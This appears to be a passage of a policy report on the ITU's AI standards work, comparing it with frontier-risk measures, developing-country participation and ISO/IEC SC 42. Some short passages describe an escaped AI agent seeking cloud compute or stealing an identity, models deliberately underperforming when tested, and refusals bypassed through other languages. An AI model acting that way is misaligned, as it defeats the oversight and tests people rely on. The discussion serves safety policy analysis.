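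Study Group 21, which covers multimedia, has more than 150 AI-related Recommendations, including F.748.44 and a new standard on embodied AI, such as robots. It created a focus group on embodied AI on 19 February, before the July summit, and the focus group first met online in May.

ITU's *Focus Group on Embodied Artificial Intelligence for Multimedia Technologies Terms of Reference* limits the group to multimedia and gives it one year, unless the study group extends its term. The group is supposed to identify criteria and benchmarks for safety, performance, accessibility, usability and reliability. The obvious harm is that a robot injures someone, but the document also covers robots that become unstable during long tasks.

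So far, safety is a small part of the planned output. ITU's *Work-Programme* (2026), dated 23 July, lists 22 documents, many of them use cases and system designs for robots in homes, factories, warehouses and electrical switchgear. Only one has "safety" in its title, and it covers robots that supervise safety at power-grid sites, not the safety of the robots themselves. The group may still produce something a tester can use, because one planned report deals with dependability and another document with ways to evaluate how people and robots interact. In July, only five of the 22 documents had a draft text on record.

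### Deepfakes and watermarks

The ITU's collaboration with ISO, IEC and others on multimedia authenticity addresses fraud and deception. Its two papers on deepfake detection, one technical and one on policy, place no duty on anyone who makes or distributes a fake.

At its June meeting, Study Group 17 considered guidelines for digital watermarking, in which software hides a signal in a file so that others can later tell where the file came from. It did not approve them, and the ITU's summary does not explain why. The group did approve a standard on detecting "interactive deception" and began a project on evaluating security in connection with deepfakes.

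A useful detection standard has to limit false alarms as well as set a minimum detection rate. Suppose a detector catches 95 per cent of fake videos and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine ones. If one video in a hundred is fake, a platform that checks a million videos will flag 9,500 fakes and 49,500 genuine videos, so only about 16 per cent of the flagged videos will be fake. This detector would still meet a standard that required only a 95 per cent detection rate.

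A tester can measure how often a watermark survives cropping or compressing an image, but a criminal can use a model that adds no watermark. Work on watermarks is still worthwhile because many people will use ordinary commercial tools. It has little to do with frontier risk, except where a convincing fake is part of a larger attack, such as a cloned voice that persuades an engineer to reveal a password.

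### How the standards compare with frontier-risk measures

To limit frontier risk, some developers and governments test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks and whether it might evade human control. They also try to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, since anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Developers can also report serious incidents and set thresholds at which they will stop developing or releasing a model.

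The table compares these measures with the ITU's work. A gap in mandate means members would probably have to agree to widen what the ITU does. A gap in effort means the existing mandate seems sufficient, but nobody has proposed the work or finished it.

| Measure | Dedicated standard in force | Closest work under way | Main type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for help with weapons | None | None | Mandate |
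| Tests for cyberattack capability | None | Guidelines for a security benchmark, which set no requirements | Effort |
| Loss-of-control evaluation | None | Possible work on human oversight and unusual behaviour of agents | Effort |
| Security of model weights | None | Draft X.2211 on security requirements for AI systems | Effort |
| Incident reporting | None | Possible work on records of what agents do | Effort for a common format, mandate for a duty to report |
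| Thresholds for halting development or release | None | None | Mandate |

The second column is empty in every row. The ITU's March 2026 report lists no standard on any of these measures, though one of the ITU's many AI texts may contain a relevant clause. The third column is also empty in the rows on weapons and on thresholds.

Cyberattack capability is the clearest example of a risk that the ITU could do more to address. The New Delhi resolution assigns security to the study groups, among other subjects, and telecommunications networks are an obvious target. A standard could describe how to set up a copy of a phone network, let a model attack it and record how far it gets. Study Group 17 has experts in this field, but they would need the companies that build the strongest models to give them access.

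The ITU is probably closest to producing something useful on protecting model weights, because weights are computer files and protecting files is ordinary security work. X.2211 could require a developer to limit who can copy the weights and to watch for unusually large transfers. Even if the final text covers only general matters such as passwords and software updates, it would make theft somewhat harder.

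The ITU's limited mandate is a weaker explanation for the weapons gap than it seems. A narrow reading of Resolution 214 would exclude weapons tests because they have nothing to do with telecommunications. It would also exclude many tests of general knowledge and reasoning, yet the ITU already has a standard for those. Study Group 21 took up that subject through its work on multimedia, and no government stopped it.

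The ITU also has practical reasons to leave testing AI models for weapons risks to others. Its members know far more about networks than about biology. Publishing a detailed set of questions about pathogens could help someone who wanted to make one. The ITU could standardise the method and leave the questions with a trusted laboratory, but governments would have to agree on which laboratories to trust.

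The ITU could define a common form for incident reports, so that reports from different countries contained the same basic facts, but it could not make companies fill it in. It also could not enforce thresholds for halting a release, and these would be harder to agree on. A study group might agree on how to measure a dangerous capability, but deciding how much of it is too much is a political choice, so the draft would have to go through the traditional approval process.

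### Can agent identity limit the harm?

An AI agent that escaped its operator's control would need resources, and might try to rent computers from a cloud company. If the company requires a valid certificate and the operator has revoked the agent's, the company can refuse. The same check could stop the agent from opening a bank account or entering a hospital's network. Records of its earlier permissions would also help investigators find out who had deployed it.

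This would give companies a reason to comply that most AI safety standards lack. If banks and cloud companies turned away agents without a recognised identity, a developer that ignored the standard would lose access to customers. The ITU has experience with such rules going back to the telegraph.

The example works only if the operator notices that something is wrong and revokes the certificate in time. The cloud company has to check the certificate, and so does every competitor, or the agent will go elsewhere. Even then, a capable agent might steal a valid identity or persuade a person to rent the computers for it.

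Verifying an agent's identity is also of limited use against an attacker who controls the agent from the start. The attacker may obtain a certificate under a false name or run the agent on stolen machines that need no certificate. An agent with a genuine identity can still do serious damage within its permissions, for example if a power company has authorized it to shut down equipment.

Agent identity is still worth having, especially for agents that ordinary companies deploy and then fail to supervise.

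### Can performance benchmarks become safety tests?

The argument for building on F.748.44 is that the standards already describe how to prepare questions, run them and compare results, so an editor could add a category for dangerous knowledge without starting again. There also seems to be demand for more testers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that participants in the 2026 meetings generally agreed on the need for independent evaluation beyond AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models.

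Better performance tests can also help indirectly, because a government that sees a sudden jump in a model's reasoning score might look more closely at what else the model can do. Reliability is itself a safety matter when a hospital or an air-traffic system depends on a model's answers.

But a dangerous-capability test is harder to run than an exam. A multiple-choice question can show that a model knows which chemicals are poisonous, but not whether it would guide a beginner through every step of making a weapon and correct mistakes along the way. Testers may have to try many prompts and tools to find out what a model can do, a process known as elicitation. If they stop too soon, they may conclude that a model is safe when the test was too weak to reveal its abilities. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, includes advice on how to repeat and improve elicitation in its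 account of shared practice among government testers.

A standard written for ordinary benchmarks won't automatically work for tests of dangerous capabilities, partly because the developer's incentives are different. A company wants a high score on an ordinary benchmark, so it has every reason to show its model at its best, but it wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test and may have little interest in helping testers find the model's full ability. The model may also underperform, either because its training taught it to avoid the subject or because it detects that it is being tested and withholds its full ability.

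The standards could also give false reassurance. A company could truthfully advertise that independent testers had assessed its model under a United Nations standard, even if nobody had asked the model about weapons, cyberattacks or evading control. A buyer might take the claim to mean that the model was safe.

Adding a few dangerous questions to F.748.44 would not solve these problems. A useful version would need secret questions, skilled testers with deep access to the model, and a rule about what happens after a bad result. The ITU could write down parts of that method, but it currently has no laboratory to carry it out and no authority to make developers take part.

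## Does participation by developing countries strengthen or weaken provisions on frontier risk?

Developing countries hold most of the votes at the ITU, and very few of them apart from China have companies that build the most capable AI models. A government with no such company to protect has less reason to resist rules on frontier risk. But it may also care much more about getting AI into its schools and hospitals than about how the next model could be misused.

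The ITU has not published any provision on frontier risk, so researchers cannot check whether developing countries supported strong or weak texts. The available evidence covers who attends meetings, who writes documents, and what developing countries have asked for.

### What would a strong provision look like?

A strong provision would name a severe risk, impose a duty and allow an outsider to check compliance. The countries where companies build the models, or where people use them, would also have to adopt it. Suppose a standard required developers to test whether a new model can break into a phone network, and to show a regulator the results before release. If the United States and China wrote this into law, it would cover most of the leading developers. If only Kenya and Brazil did, a developer based elsewhere could ignore it at home but might have to comply to sell in those two countries.

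The Asia-Pacific safety proposal of 2024 would not have met this standard even if it had passed unchanged, because it concerned risks to networks and gave tasks to study groups, not developers.

### Who attends and who writes?

ITU-T's advisory group, which checks whether proposed study Questions fit a group's mandate, met in Geneva in January 2026. ITU's *Final List of Participants* (2026) shows delegates from 50 of the 194 Member States. Fourteen of the 50 were African, six were least developed countries, and three were small island states (Comoros, the Dominican Republic and Papua New Guinea).

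The table counts each person once.

| Delegation | Government delegates | Delegates from operators, manufacturers and research institutes |
|---|---|---|
| China | 2 | 31 |
| South Korea | 11 | 3 |
| United States | 10 | 4 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7 | 0 |
| India | 5 | 1 |
| Brazil | 3 | 0 |
| All of Africa | 23 | 8 |

South Korea sent almost half as many officials as the 14 African governments combined. Ten of those governments each had only one delegate, who could not follow two drafting sessions at once. Six took part only online, which makes it harder to join the informal conversations where delegates often settle disputed wording.

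This was one meeting, and governments attend Plenipotentiary Conferences in far greater numbers. But written contributions show a similar concentration over a much longer period. Klotz (2023), in *Who drives the international standardisation of telecommunication and digitalisation?*, counted 49,076 contributions to ITU-T study groups between 2000 and September 2022. China supplied 35 per cent, South Korea 12 per cent and the United States 9 per cent. Everyone else, including Japan and the whole of Europe, supplied the remaining 44 per cent. China's share rose from about 4 per cent in 2002 to 55 per cent in 2021.

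Klotz also found that most national governments, 153 in all, had contributed at least once in the past two decades. But a single paper has little effect on a standard that other members revise at every meeting. Only one of the 50 papers sampled from the 2024 Rennes meeting came from Africa.

Developing countries hold formal posts. A Saudi official chairs the advisory group, and its vice-chairs include delegates from Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire, Brazil and Uzbekistan. In the study groups, however, ITU (2025) recorded 21 absences by vice-chairs at meetings between July 2024 and April 2025. Uzbekistan accounted for five, African countries for six, and Türkiye, India, Argentina, Brazil, Kuwait and Kyrgyzstan for the rest. Some absentees had good reasons (one was on maternity leave), but no vice-chair from Western Europe, North America, China, Japan or South Korea missed a meeting.

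### Has the ITU closed the "standardization gap"?

Governments adopted their first resolution on this problem, Resolution 44, in 2004. The programme under it pays for delegates' travel, trains them and supports regional groups, in which neighbouring countries prepare joint papers for a study group. According to ITU's *Report on the Implementation of the Strategic Plan* (2026), the programme awarded 713 fellowships and organised 62 regional group meetings and 62 training events between 2022 and 2025.

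These figures measure activity, not whether delegates who received fellowships changed any standard. In the first four months of 2025, delegates requested 162 travel fellowships and the ITU awarded 71.

The programme appears to have had no independent evaluation. The nearest thing is an analysis of African participation published by the ITU (2018). According to that analysis, the African regional group attached to Study Group 13 raised African attendance at the study group's own meetings, but African participation overall was still "weak and rather erratic".

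Governments reached a similar judgement six years later. In the edition of Resolution 44 that the ITU (2024) published after New Delhi, they noted that developing countries' participation had grown but was "often limited to the final approval and implementation stages". A government that joins that late can oppose a draft but can hardly add a chapter on cyberattack tests, so developing countries have more power to stop a provision on frontier risk than to strengthen one.

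Some developing countries are still concerned about the problem. In January 2026 the advisory group received South Africa's *Contribution on Participation in Plenary Deliberations and Decision-Making by Developing Countries* (2026), which only registered ITU users can read.

The network of regional groups also covers some AI subjects better than others. In May 2025 the ITU listed 26 groups, eight of them African. Africa and the Arab states each had a group for Study Group 17, which works on security, but no region had one for Study Group 21, which handles the foundation-model benchmark. The only group the ITU added by the end of the year was for optical and other transport networks. An African government can therefore use a regional group to prepare for discussions of AI security, but not for discussions of how the ITU tests AI models.

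Wealthier governments pay for part of the training. Japan has funded a project on AI standards in Asia and the Pacific that had held four workshops for more than 200 people by December 2025. This funding is useful, but it gives the donor some influence over which subjects new delegates learn about first.

### Do access and skills crowd out severe risks?

The main argument that participation weakens these provisions is that developing countries will spend scarce conference time on cheap internet access, training and technology transfer. The best evidence comes from Africa. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026 by ten African governments and the African Union. They also read AI strategies from 13 countries and the Union, and rated how much weight each gave to development and to safety.

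All 13 national strategies scored high on development. Only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored high on safety, while those of Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal and Zambia scored low. Only Morocco's speeches and statements scored high on safety. Ethiopia's strategy scored fairly well on safety, but its public statements did not. Its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

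When these governments discuss safety, they mostly mean disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. Kenya's strategy also covers "data colonialism" and the power of large platforms, and Nigeria's includes a formal method for assessing risk. Iluobe and Selvan found little about the risks of increasingly capable frontier models, even though they had chosen some of the continent's most engaged governments.

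The ratings are two readers' judgements of a small set of documents, and a speech at an investment conference would be unlikely to warn about bioweapons anyway. Still, the pattern is consistent enough that African governments would probably not bring a proposal on loss of control to the ITU without outside encouragement.

A proposal on cyberattacks is more plausible. Iluobe and Selvan distinguish "proximate" risks, which come from existing systems and include cybercrime, from "structural" ones, such as concentrated power and AI that pursues harmful goals. Frontier risk includes both kinds, because a major AI-assisted cyberattack is an extreme version of the cybercrime African ministries already worry about. According to the ITU, 132 countries had a national team to respond to computer incidents by 2024, which left about 60 without one. Those countries would have good reason to want models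 tested for hacking ability before release.

Some people say safety gets low priority because governments have to deal with electricity and clinics first. Iluobe and Selvan accept part of this but reply that the harms are already here, citing altered audio clips in Kenya's 2022 election and OpenAI's report of attempts to influence Ghana's presidential election with generative AI. They also argue that technology companies influence which issues governments treat as urgent. Their reply is convincing for disinformation but less so for loss of control, which remains uncertain and which a ministry in Lusaka can do little about alone.

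The ITU's own record doesn't fit the crowding-out argument very well. In Bucharest, the African group asked for help with both skills and safety, and got help only with skills. The text that Egypt steered through in Baku three years later was about assistance and training, possibly because African governments had concluded that these were the requests others would accept.

### Bargains and borrowed expertise

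Regional groups at an ITU conference negotiate on dozens of subjects at once, so a group can give up a clause on AI risk in return for help with something it values more. The result in Bucharest, which included training but no risk mechanisms, resembles such a trade, but nobody has published evidence that African negotiators made one. They may have argued for both and won only the training.

Developing countries' dependence on allies is easier to see. In the 2020 debate over "New IP", Burundi supported the Chinese side on behalf of ten African countries. A government with one delegate, or none, can't assess hundreds of technical drafts and has to trust somebody's advice. But it doesn't always follow its neighbours or a large partner. Kenya refused to sign the 2012 telecommunication treaty, which China, Nigeria and South Africa all signed.

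A small delegation's dependence on an ally for AI expertise weakens a frontier-risk provision only if the ally opposes the provision or has no interest in it. The two countries with the most expertise to share currently fit that description. The United States wants the ITU to stay out of AI governance, and the main evaluation standard that Chinese members have promoted measures performance. A small delegation that adopted either country's position would have nothing to propose on frontier risk. If a government with its own AI safety institute helped with drafting instead, the same dependence could produce a stronger text.

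### What could developing countries add?

An ITU rule on frontier risk would be easier to defend if countries on every continent had helped write it. Otherwise, governments that use AI but don't build it could dismiss the rule as an attempt by rich countries to protect their lead. Broad participation would help persuade a regulator in Nairobi or Dhaka to apply the rule, but it wouldn't persuade a developer whose own government had rejected the rule.

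*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun and colleagues, 2025) argues that the governance of large-scale AI risks will be incomplete without African perspectives. It also warns that a focus on technical safety could overlook AI's social and economic effects, to which Africa is more vulnerable. The first point suggests that African participation could strengthen a provision on frontier risk, but broadening the provision to address the second could weaken it. A text that covers weapons, unemployment, biased lending and deepfakes may win more support, but it will probably treat each in less detail, and a study group can more easily satisfy it without addressing the severe risks.

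Wider participation could improve the tests for frontier risk. Iluobe and Selvan cite research by Ireri and colleagues showing that safety evaluations designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings, partly because of the number of languages. If a model refused a dangerous request in English but answered it in Hausa, testers who worked only in English would pass it. Anyone with a translation tool could exploit the same gap, so finding it would protect people far beyond Nigeria. This is the clearest way developing countries could strengthen a provision on frontier risk, and it depends on their experts taking part in drafting rather than on their votes.

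Participation by developing countries could also help with implementation. Many of them already rely on ITU standards because they cannot write their own. If 60 such countries wrote the same test into law, their combined market would be large enough to make compliance worthwhile for developers. If only one did, a developer would probably delay its product there instead.

The voting argument is the strongest in theory, since developing countries have enough votes to order a study of frontier risk, but they have not tried to do so. The African and Arab proposals on AI in 2026 were reportedly modest, and no developing country has publicly asked the ITU for standards on dangerous capabilities. At the July 2026 summit, someone asked Annalena Baerbock, then president of the UN General Assembly, how the UN could give the Global South real power over AI rules. According to Stokel-Walker, she began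 her answer by conceding that agreement among all member states was "almost impossible".

### China, India, Brazil, the Gulf and the poorest countries

China votes as a developing country, but its position in AI is very different from Burundi's. Its companies build some of the most capable models and would have to comply with any strict duty to test them. China helped to draft the 2024 proposal on AI safety in networks, so it doesn't object to safety language as such. Its members have the most influence in the drafting groups, where they have mainly produced performance benchmarks and requirements for particular products. At the 2026 summit, its industry minister, Li Lecheng, called for building "AI for good" into the whole process of developing standards, but that phrase doesn't make clear whether severe risks are included.

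**India** often works with China at the ITU but does not reliably side with it. India helped with the 2024 safety draft and joined China and Viet Nam in the 2026 proposal on AI. In 2024 it also joined China in proposing a new study Question on "user centric networking for emerging web". Global Partners Digital's *Advocacy Bytes* (2024) reports that several delegations and companies objected to the Question's very broad scope and to weak analysis of other standards bodies' existing work. But India refused to sign the 2012 treaty that China supported. India has a huge number of users and a growing technology industry, so it could gain from a common test of foreign models and still dislike one that slowed its own developers. Its choice would matter more than most countries' because few companies could afford to leave the Indian market.

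Brazil has been less active on AI at the ITU. It sent three officials, one of them a vice-chair, and no companies to the advisory group in January 2026. No Latin American government is a known sponsor of the AI proposals in Bucharest, New Delhi, Baku or Doha. The region may simply prefer to discuss AI elsewhere, but nothing in the ITU record shows how Brazil would vote on frontier risk.

The Gulf states can fund their own participation. Saudi Arabia, like China, India and Brazil, is among the 15 largest government contributors to the ITU's budget, according to Klotz. It sent seven officials to the same meeting, while Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates sent one or two each. Several Gulf governments are investing heavily in data centres and buying advanced chips from American companies, so they have reason to want secure AI but little reason to quarrel with the United States over how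 to govern it.

The least developed countries have the most to gain from the ITU's older work. The ITU reports that in 2025 only 23 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet, compared with over 90 per cent in high-income ones. Most of these governments missed the January 2026 meeting, and the six that took part had one delegate each. Rwanda has been more active politically than technically. Its president co-chairs the ITU's new AI commission, but its delegate followed the January meeting online, and Rwandan vice-chairs missed study group meetings in both 2024 and 2025.

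These differences make it misleading to speak of a single developing-country position on frontier risk. Even the Asia-Pacific governments that endorsed the 2024 safety draft have never had to say whether they would support testing AI systems for weapons risks or loss of control.

### The AI for Good Global Commission

In July 2026 the ITU gave developing countries a much more visible part in its AI work, but not in its decisions. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) describes a new body that would bring together technology executives and heads of state and first meet in Geneva on 8 July. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, are its co-chairs, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair.

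The AI commission convened by the ITU and Salesforce has 44 founding members from five continents, according to Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission*. They include the presidents of Estonia and Iceland and ministers from Nigeria and Singapore, and Axios lists policymakers from Kazakhstan, Namibia and Saudi Arabia. The American and Chinese governments have no seat. The business members include the heads of Qualcomm, Vodafone, Grab and Cohere, a Canadian company that builds AI models. India's representatives include the billionaires Sunil Mittal and Mukesh Ambani, according to Entrepreneur India's *Sunil Mittal, Mukesh Ambani Among 40 Founding Members*.

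The Commission cannot make rules. Its agenda is access to AI, skills and the use of AI on global problems, and its founding document presents the 2.2 billion people still offline as the main group it should serve. The ITU says AI also raises urgent questions about trust, accountability and human agency, which is as close as the stated aims come to frontier risk.

The model is the Broadband Commission, which the ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. Stokel-Walker points out that after 15 years of its advocacy, a quarter of the world's population is still not connected. This suggests that a group of presidents and executives can draw attention to a goal without being able to achieve it, though the test is slightly unfair because a commission doesn't build networks itself.

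During the summit, civil society groups complained that the ITU had left them out. Thirty-seven organisations and 11 individuals signed the *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026), published by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law. More than half of the organisations work mainly in Africa, Asia, Latin America or the Arab world, among them KICTANet in Kenya, IT for Change in India and InternetLab in Brazil. The signatories welcomed the Commission but objected to the apparent lack of meaningful representation for civil society and academics. They asked for independent members, a regular way to contribute expertise, and an explanation of how the Commission relates to the UN's other AI bodies.

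Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that local organisations are the first to hear from people affected by AI. Giulio Coppi of the campaign group Access Now complained that people at the summit had spent the week listening to industry's idea of "good".

The ITU lists civil society among the groups the Commission brings together, and says that new commissioners will join and widen the range of views. The ITU's *AI for Good Commission Strategic Overview* mentions the other UN bodies only to say that the Commission will complement the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

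The letter's signatories have a good case about representation. A minister or a telecoms billionaire from a developing country may have very different interests from a farmer whose loan application an AI system has rejected. It is less clear that meeting their demands would strengthen provisions on frontier risk. The letter mentions international security and increasingly powerful systems, but most of its examples concern human rights, such as privacy, free expression, children's rights and labour protections. Academics might make more of a difference on severe risks, since many study how to test models and none has to sell them.

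The Commission offers some support for the crowding-out argument. It is the ITU's most prominent new AI body and has an African president as co-chair, and its agenda prioritizes access and doesn't include dangerous capabilities. But the ITU and Salesforce also shaped that agenda, and both had their own reasons to prefer a popular cause to a contentious one.

### How much is due to American opposition?

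So far, developing countries have asked the ITU to pay more attention to AI risks than the final texts do, but they have not asked it to deal with frontier risk. It is hard to conclude more than this because the United States has tried to keep the ITU's AI work narrow at three of the same conferences.

Sponsors from developing regions had introduced the risk and safety language that was lost in Bucharest and New Delhi, so developing countries' participation can't have caused its loss. American opposition probably contributed, but so did opposition from Canada and, in different years, Europe and Australia. In Doha, the American proposal to ban work on AI governance may have forced developing countries to defend the existing resolution instead of improving it.

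The first drafts are more useful evidence, because American negotiators had not yet had a chance to change them. None of the published drafts from developing-country sponsors mentions weapons or loss of control. At least in Africa, it is more likely that the sponsors gave these risks low priority than that they left them out because they expected a refusal. African governments' speeches and strategies, which were written for other audiences, do not mention them either.

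The summary of the foundation-model benchmark standard no longer contains the early reference to models' risks to society, although no American company or official is on record as opposing the standard. In that case, the lack of a frontier-risk provision had more to do with who wrote the draft and how few others took part than with American pressure.

A better test would be a draft standard that developing countries had their own reasons to want, such as one for measuring whether an AI model can attack a phone network. The African and Arab regional groups for Study Group 17 could propose it as part of the ITU's existing security work. If the United States then blocked it, American opposition would be the obvious explanation for its failure. If nobody proposed it even after the ITU had paid for experts from developing countries to attend, the explanation would have to be that their governments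 wanted other things more.

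## How does ITU work relate to ISO and IEC?

A government that dislikes a proposed ITU standard on AI can argue that the work belongs elsewhere. The most likely alternatives are two other Geneva organisations, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). ISO dates from 1947 and draws experts from more than 170 countries, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 1*. The IEC covers electrical and electronic technology. Both are federations of national standards bodies, not of governments. Some of these bodies are private, such as the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), while others, such as China's and South Korea's, are part of the state.

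In 2017 the two organisations' joint committee on information technology, JTC 1, set up a subcommittee on AI called SC 42. It wrote ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known standard on how an organisation should manage AI. ANSI runs the secretariat, and Wael Diab, an American, has been chair from the start. ISO lists his term as running until the end of 2027. *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2025) lists 49 participating members, 26 observers, 40 published documents and 61 active projects as of September 2025.

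### Who proposes, who votes and who pays

ISO and IEC share a set of procedural rules, the ISO/IEC Directives, so for AI the comparison is really between two systems.

| | ITU-T | ISO and IEC (SC 42) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments, plus companies without a vote | One national standards body per country |
| Who may propose a project | Governments and Sector Members | National bodies, other committees, the secretariat and some partner organisations |
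| Needed to start | Agreement in the study group | Two thirds of participating members voting, with five of them committing experts |
| Needed to approve a standard at the last stage | At a meeting, no government opposed, or at most one, depending on the route | Two thirds of participating members voting, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Main income | Government contributions and company fees | Dues from national bodies and sales of standards |
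| Price of the text | Mostly free | Usually for sale |

A final draft fails if more than a quarter of the votes are against it, which makes approval harder than the two-thirds requirement alone would. If all 49 participating members of SC 42 voted and nobody else did, two thirds would be 33 votes, but the draft would need 37 to pass, so 13 countries could block it. Other national bodies may also vote at this stage, which changes the numbers. A single government can stop a draft on the ITU's traditional route, but neither the United States nor China could do so alone in SC 42.

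Outright defeats are uncommon because committees try to reach consensus before the final ballot. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) records unanimous support for every resolution unless otherwise noted.

A company can file a paper at the ITU in its own name. To influence SC 42, it normally joins its country's national committee, where it has to persuade the other members, including its competitors, before the country takes a position. A multinational can join several national committees through its subsidiaries.

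According to ISO's form, a new proposal goes to the committee's secretariat, which for SC 42 is ANSI. ANSI administers the ballot but cannot decide the result. Some international organisations can also propose projects, and the OECD has done so successfully. The ITU has the same liaison status in SC 42 as the OECD, so it could also propose a project there but could not vote on it.

The difference in price matters to small companies and poor governments. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) reports that SC 42 supported a request in April 2023 to make its standard on AI concepts and terminology free, which implies that free access is not the rule.

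The ITU also does better at getting developing countries to attend its meetings. SC 42 counts a third of its 75 member countries (about 25) as developing, but doesn't say how many of those have full voting status. Its parent committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1, listed 26 countries at its May 2026 plenary in São Paulo (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). Two were African (Nigeria and South Africa) and none was a least developed country. The ITU-T advisory group's January 2026 meeting had delegates from 14 African countries and six least developed countries.

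Leadership in SC 42 is also concentrated in richer countries. In 2025, two of its five main working groups had leaders from Ireland, and the other three had leaders from the United States, Japan and China. A South African representing the partner committee co-led a joint group on language processing.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 and 23894 ask of an organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies and procedures through which an organisation controls its use or development of AI. The organisation decides which activities the system covers, adopts an AI policy and assigns responsibilities. It then assesses the risks, chooses controls to reduce them and considers how its AI could affect individuals and society. It must also keep records, audit itself, have managers review the results and correct what went wrong.

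An outside auditor can certify that the organisation does all this. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) contrasts 42001 with SC 42's guidance documents, such as ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment. In July 2025 SC 42 added a standard that requires certification bodies to have specialised knowledge of AI.

ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing AI risks, adapting the general risk management standard ISO 31000. A bank following it to manage an AI system that decides on loans would first define the system's purpose and how many wrongful refusals it would accept. It would then list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how serious each problem is, and compare the results with its limit. If the risk was too high, the bank might retrain the system or have staff check every refusal.

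The method is sensible, but it suits a loan system much better than a frontier model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that both standards mainly address narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and were largely developed before general-purpose models. Risk managers usually start from a system's intended use, but a general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and its possible misuses depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. The paper describes the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, and most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

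ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which can include a company's profits. As Ziosi and colleagues point out, a separate ISO/IEC guide on safety defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 partly makes up for ISO 31000's lack of focus on such harm. But the organisation still chooses its own risk criteria, so a developer could keep excellent records and hold a valid certificate while having a very high tolerance for catastrophic risk.

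Certification could still be useful to a developer that already runs tests for dangerous capabilities. It would give an auditor grounds to ask who received a bad result and what they did about it.

### Does any SC 42 project address frontier risk?

SC 42 has announced no project specifically on frontier risk, though several cover parts of the subject:

- **Risks of generative AI.** ISO/IEC describes project 25568 as guidance on identifying, analysing and treating these risks. In the ISO proposal form, the sponsors mention copyright infringement, attacks through prompts and users who mislead a model with false feedback. They also complain that no standard says which of the many parties involved is responsible for what.
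- **Testing.** Singapore has proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses). According to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026), it was on the agenda when SC 42 met in Singapore in April 2026.
- **Incident reports.** BSI's *ISO/IEC NP 25870 Artificial intelligence* sets out a plan for a common list of the data that a report on an AI incident should contain. The ITU has no comparable project.
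- **Human control.** SC 42 agreed to hold ballots on a project about the controllability of automated AI systems in 2021 and on one about human oversight in 2023.

Singapore's proposal is the most relevant to frontier risk, because red teams can test whether a model helps with weapons as well as whether it gives rude answers. Whether they would have to test for help with weapons depends on the final text. The work on controllability is less relevant. A standard on how an operator takes over from an automated system is valuable in a factory, but it may assume that the system won't resist.

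SC 42's longer-term plans don't suggest much urgency. Less than three years after ChatGPT's release, the working group on computational methods listed a "potential AGI related topic" among its ideas for five or more years ahead.

The clearest work on frontier risk is a national project in the United States. In June 2026 ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited experts to join the project, which is meant to cover the whole process of managing the "unique risks" of frontier AI, including cybersecurity and biological threats. INCITS, the organisation behind the project, also coordinates American participation in SC 42, so it could propose the result there as an international standard, though it would need the support of other countries' standards bodies.

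### How the organisations work together

The ITU, ISO and IEC coordinate through the World Standards Cooperation, which they set up in 2001. Their closest form of collaboration is the common text, a single standard that the ITU and ISO/IEC both approve and publish under their own numbers. For example, the ITU's X.509 standard for digital certificates is also ISO/IEC 9594-8. In their new work on identifying AI agents, ITU members can write a separate standard that uses X.509, but they will need ISO and IEC to agree if they want to change X.509 itself.

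For other work, the organisations rely on liaison. The ITU can see SC 42's documents, and an ITU-T officer reports on JTC 1's meetings, as ITU's *Report of the ISO/IEC JTC 1 Plenary (November 2025)* (2026) shows. The three organisations also exchange lists of new projects. In the July 2026 lists, which ISO (2026) circulated, most ISO and IEC entries were proposals still at the ballot stage, but all 48 ITU entries were texts the ITU had already approved or agreed. An ISO committee that learned of an ITU project only from this list would be too late to influence it.

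Some ITU groups do make contact earlier. Two of the standards approved that month, on tunnel-inspection robots and on analysing the sounds of electrical equipment, list SC 42 as a liaison partner.

A shared database makes existing standards easier to find. Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel* reports that the database opened with over 700 standards and technical reports, and by March 2026 the ITU counted over 800 from ITU, ISO, IEC and the IEEE. Users may find that two bodies have covered the same subject, but someone still has to decide which text to follow.

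### The standards summits and the Seoul Statement

The three organisations held their first International AI Standards Summit in New Delhi in October 2024, during the ITU's standardization assembly. ITEdgeNews (2024) reports that they were already planning the database and had begun their joint work on deepfakes and watermarking. The second summit took place in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. About 270 people from 49 countries attended, according to ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026).

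In the Seoul Statement, IEC, ISO and the ITU made four commitments:

1. Incorporate "socio-technical dimensions" into standards, meaning how AI interacts with people, organisations and society.
2. Deepen the understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other.
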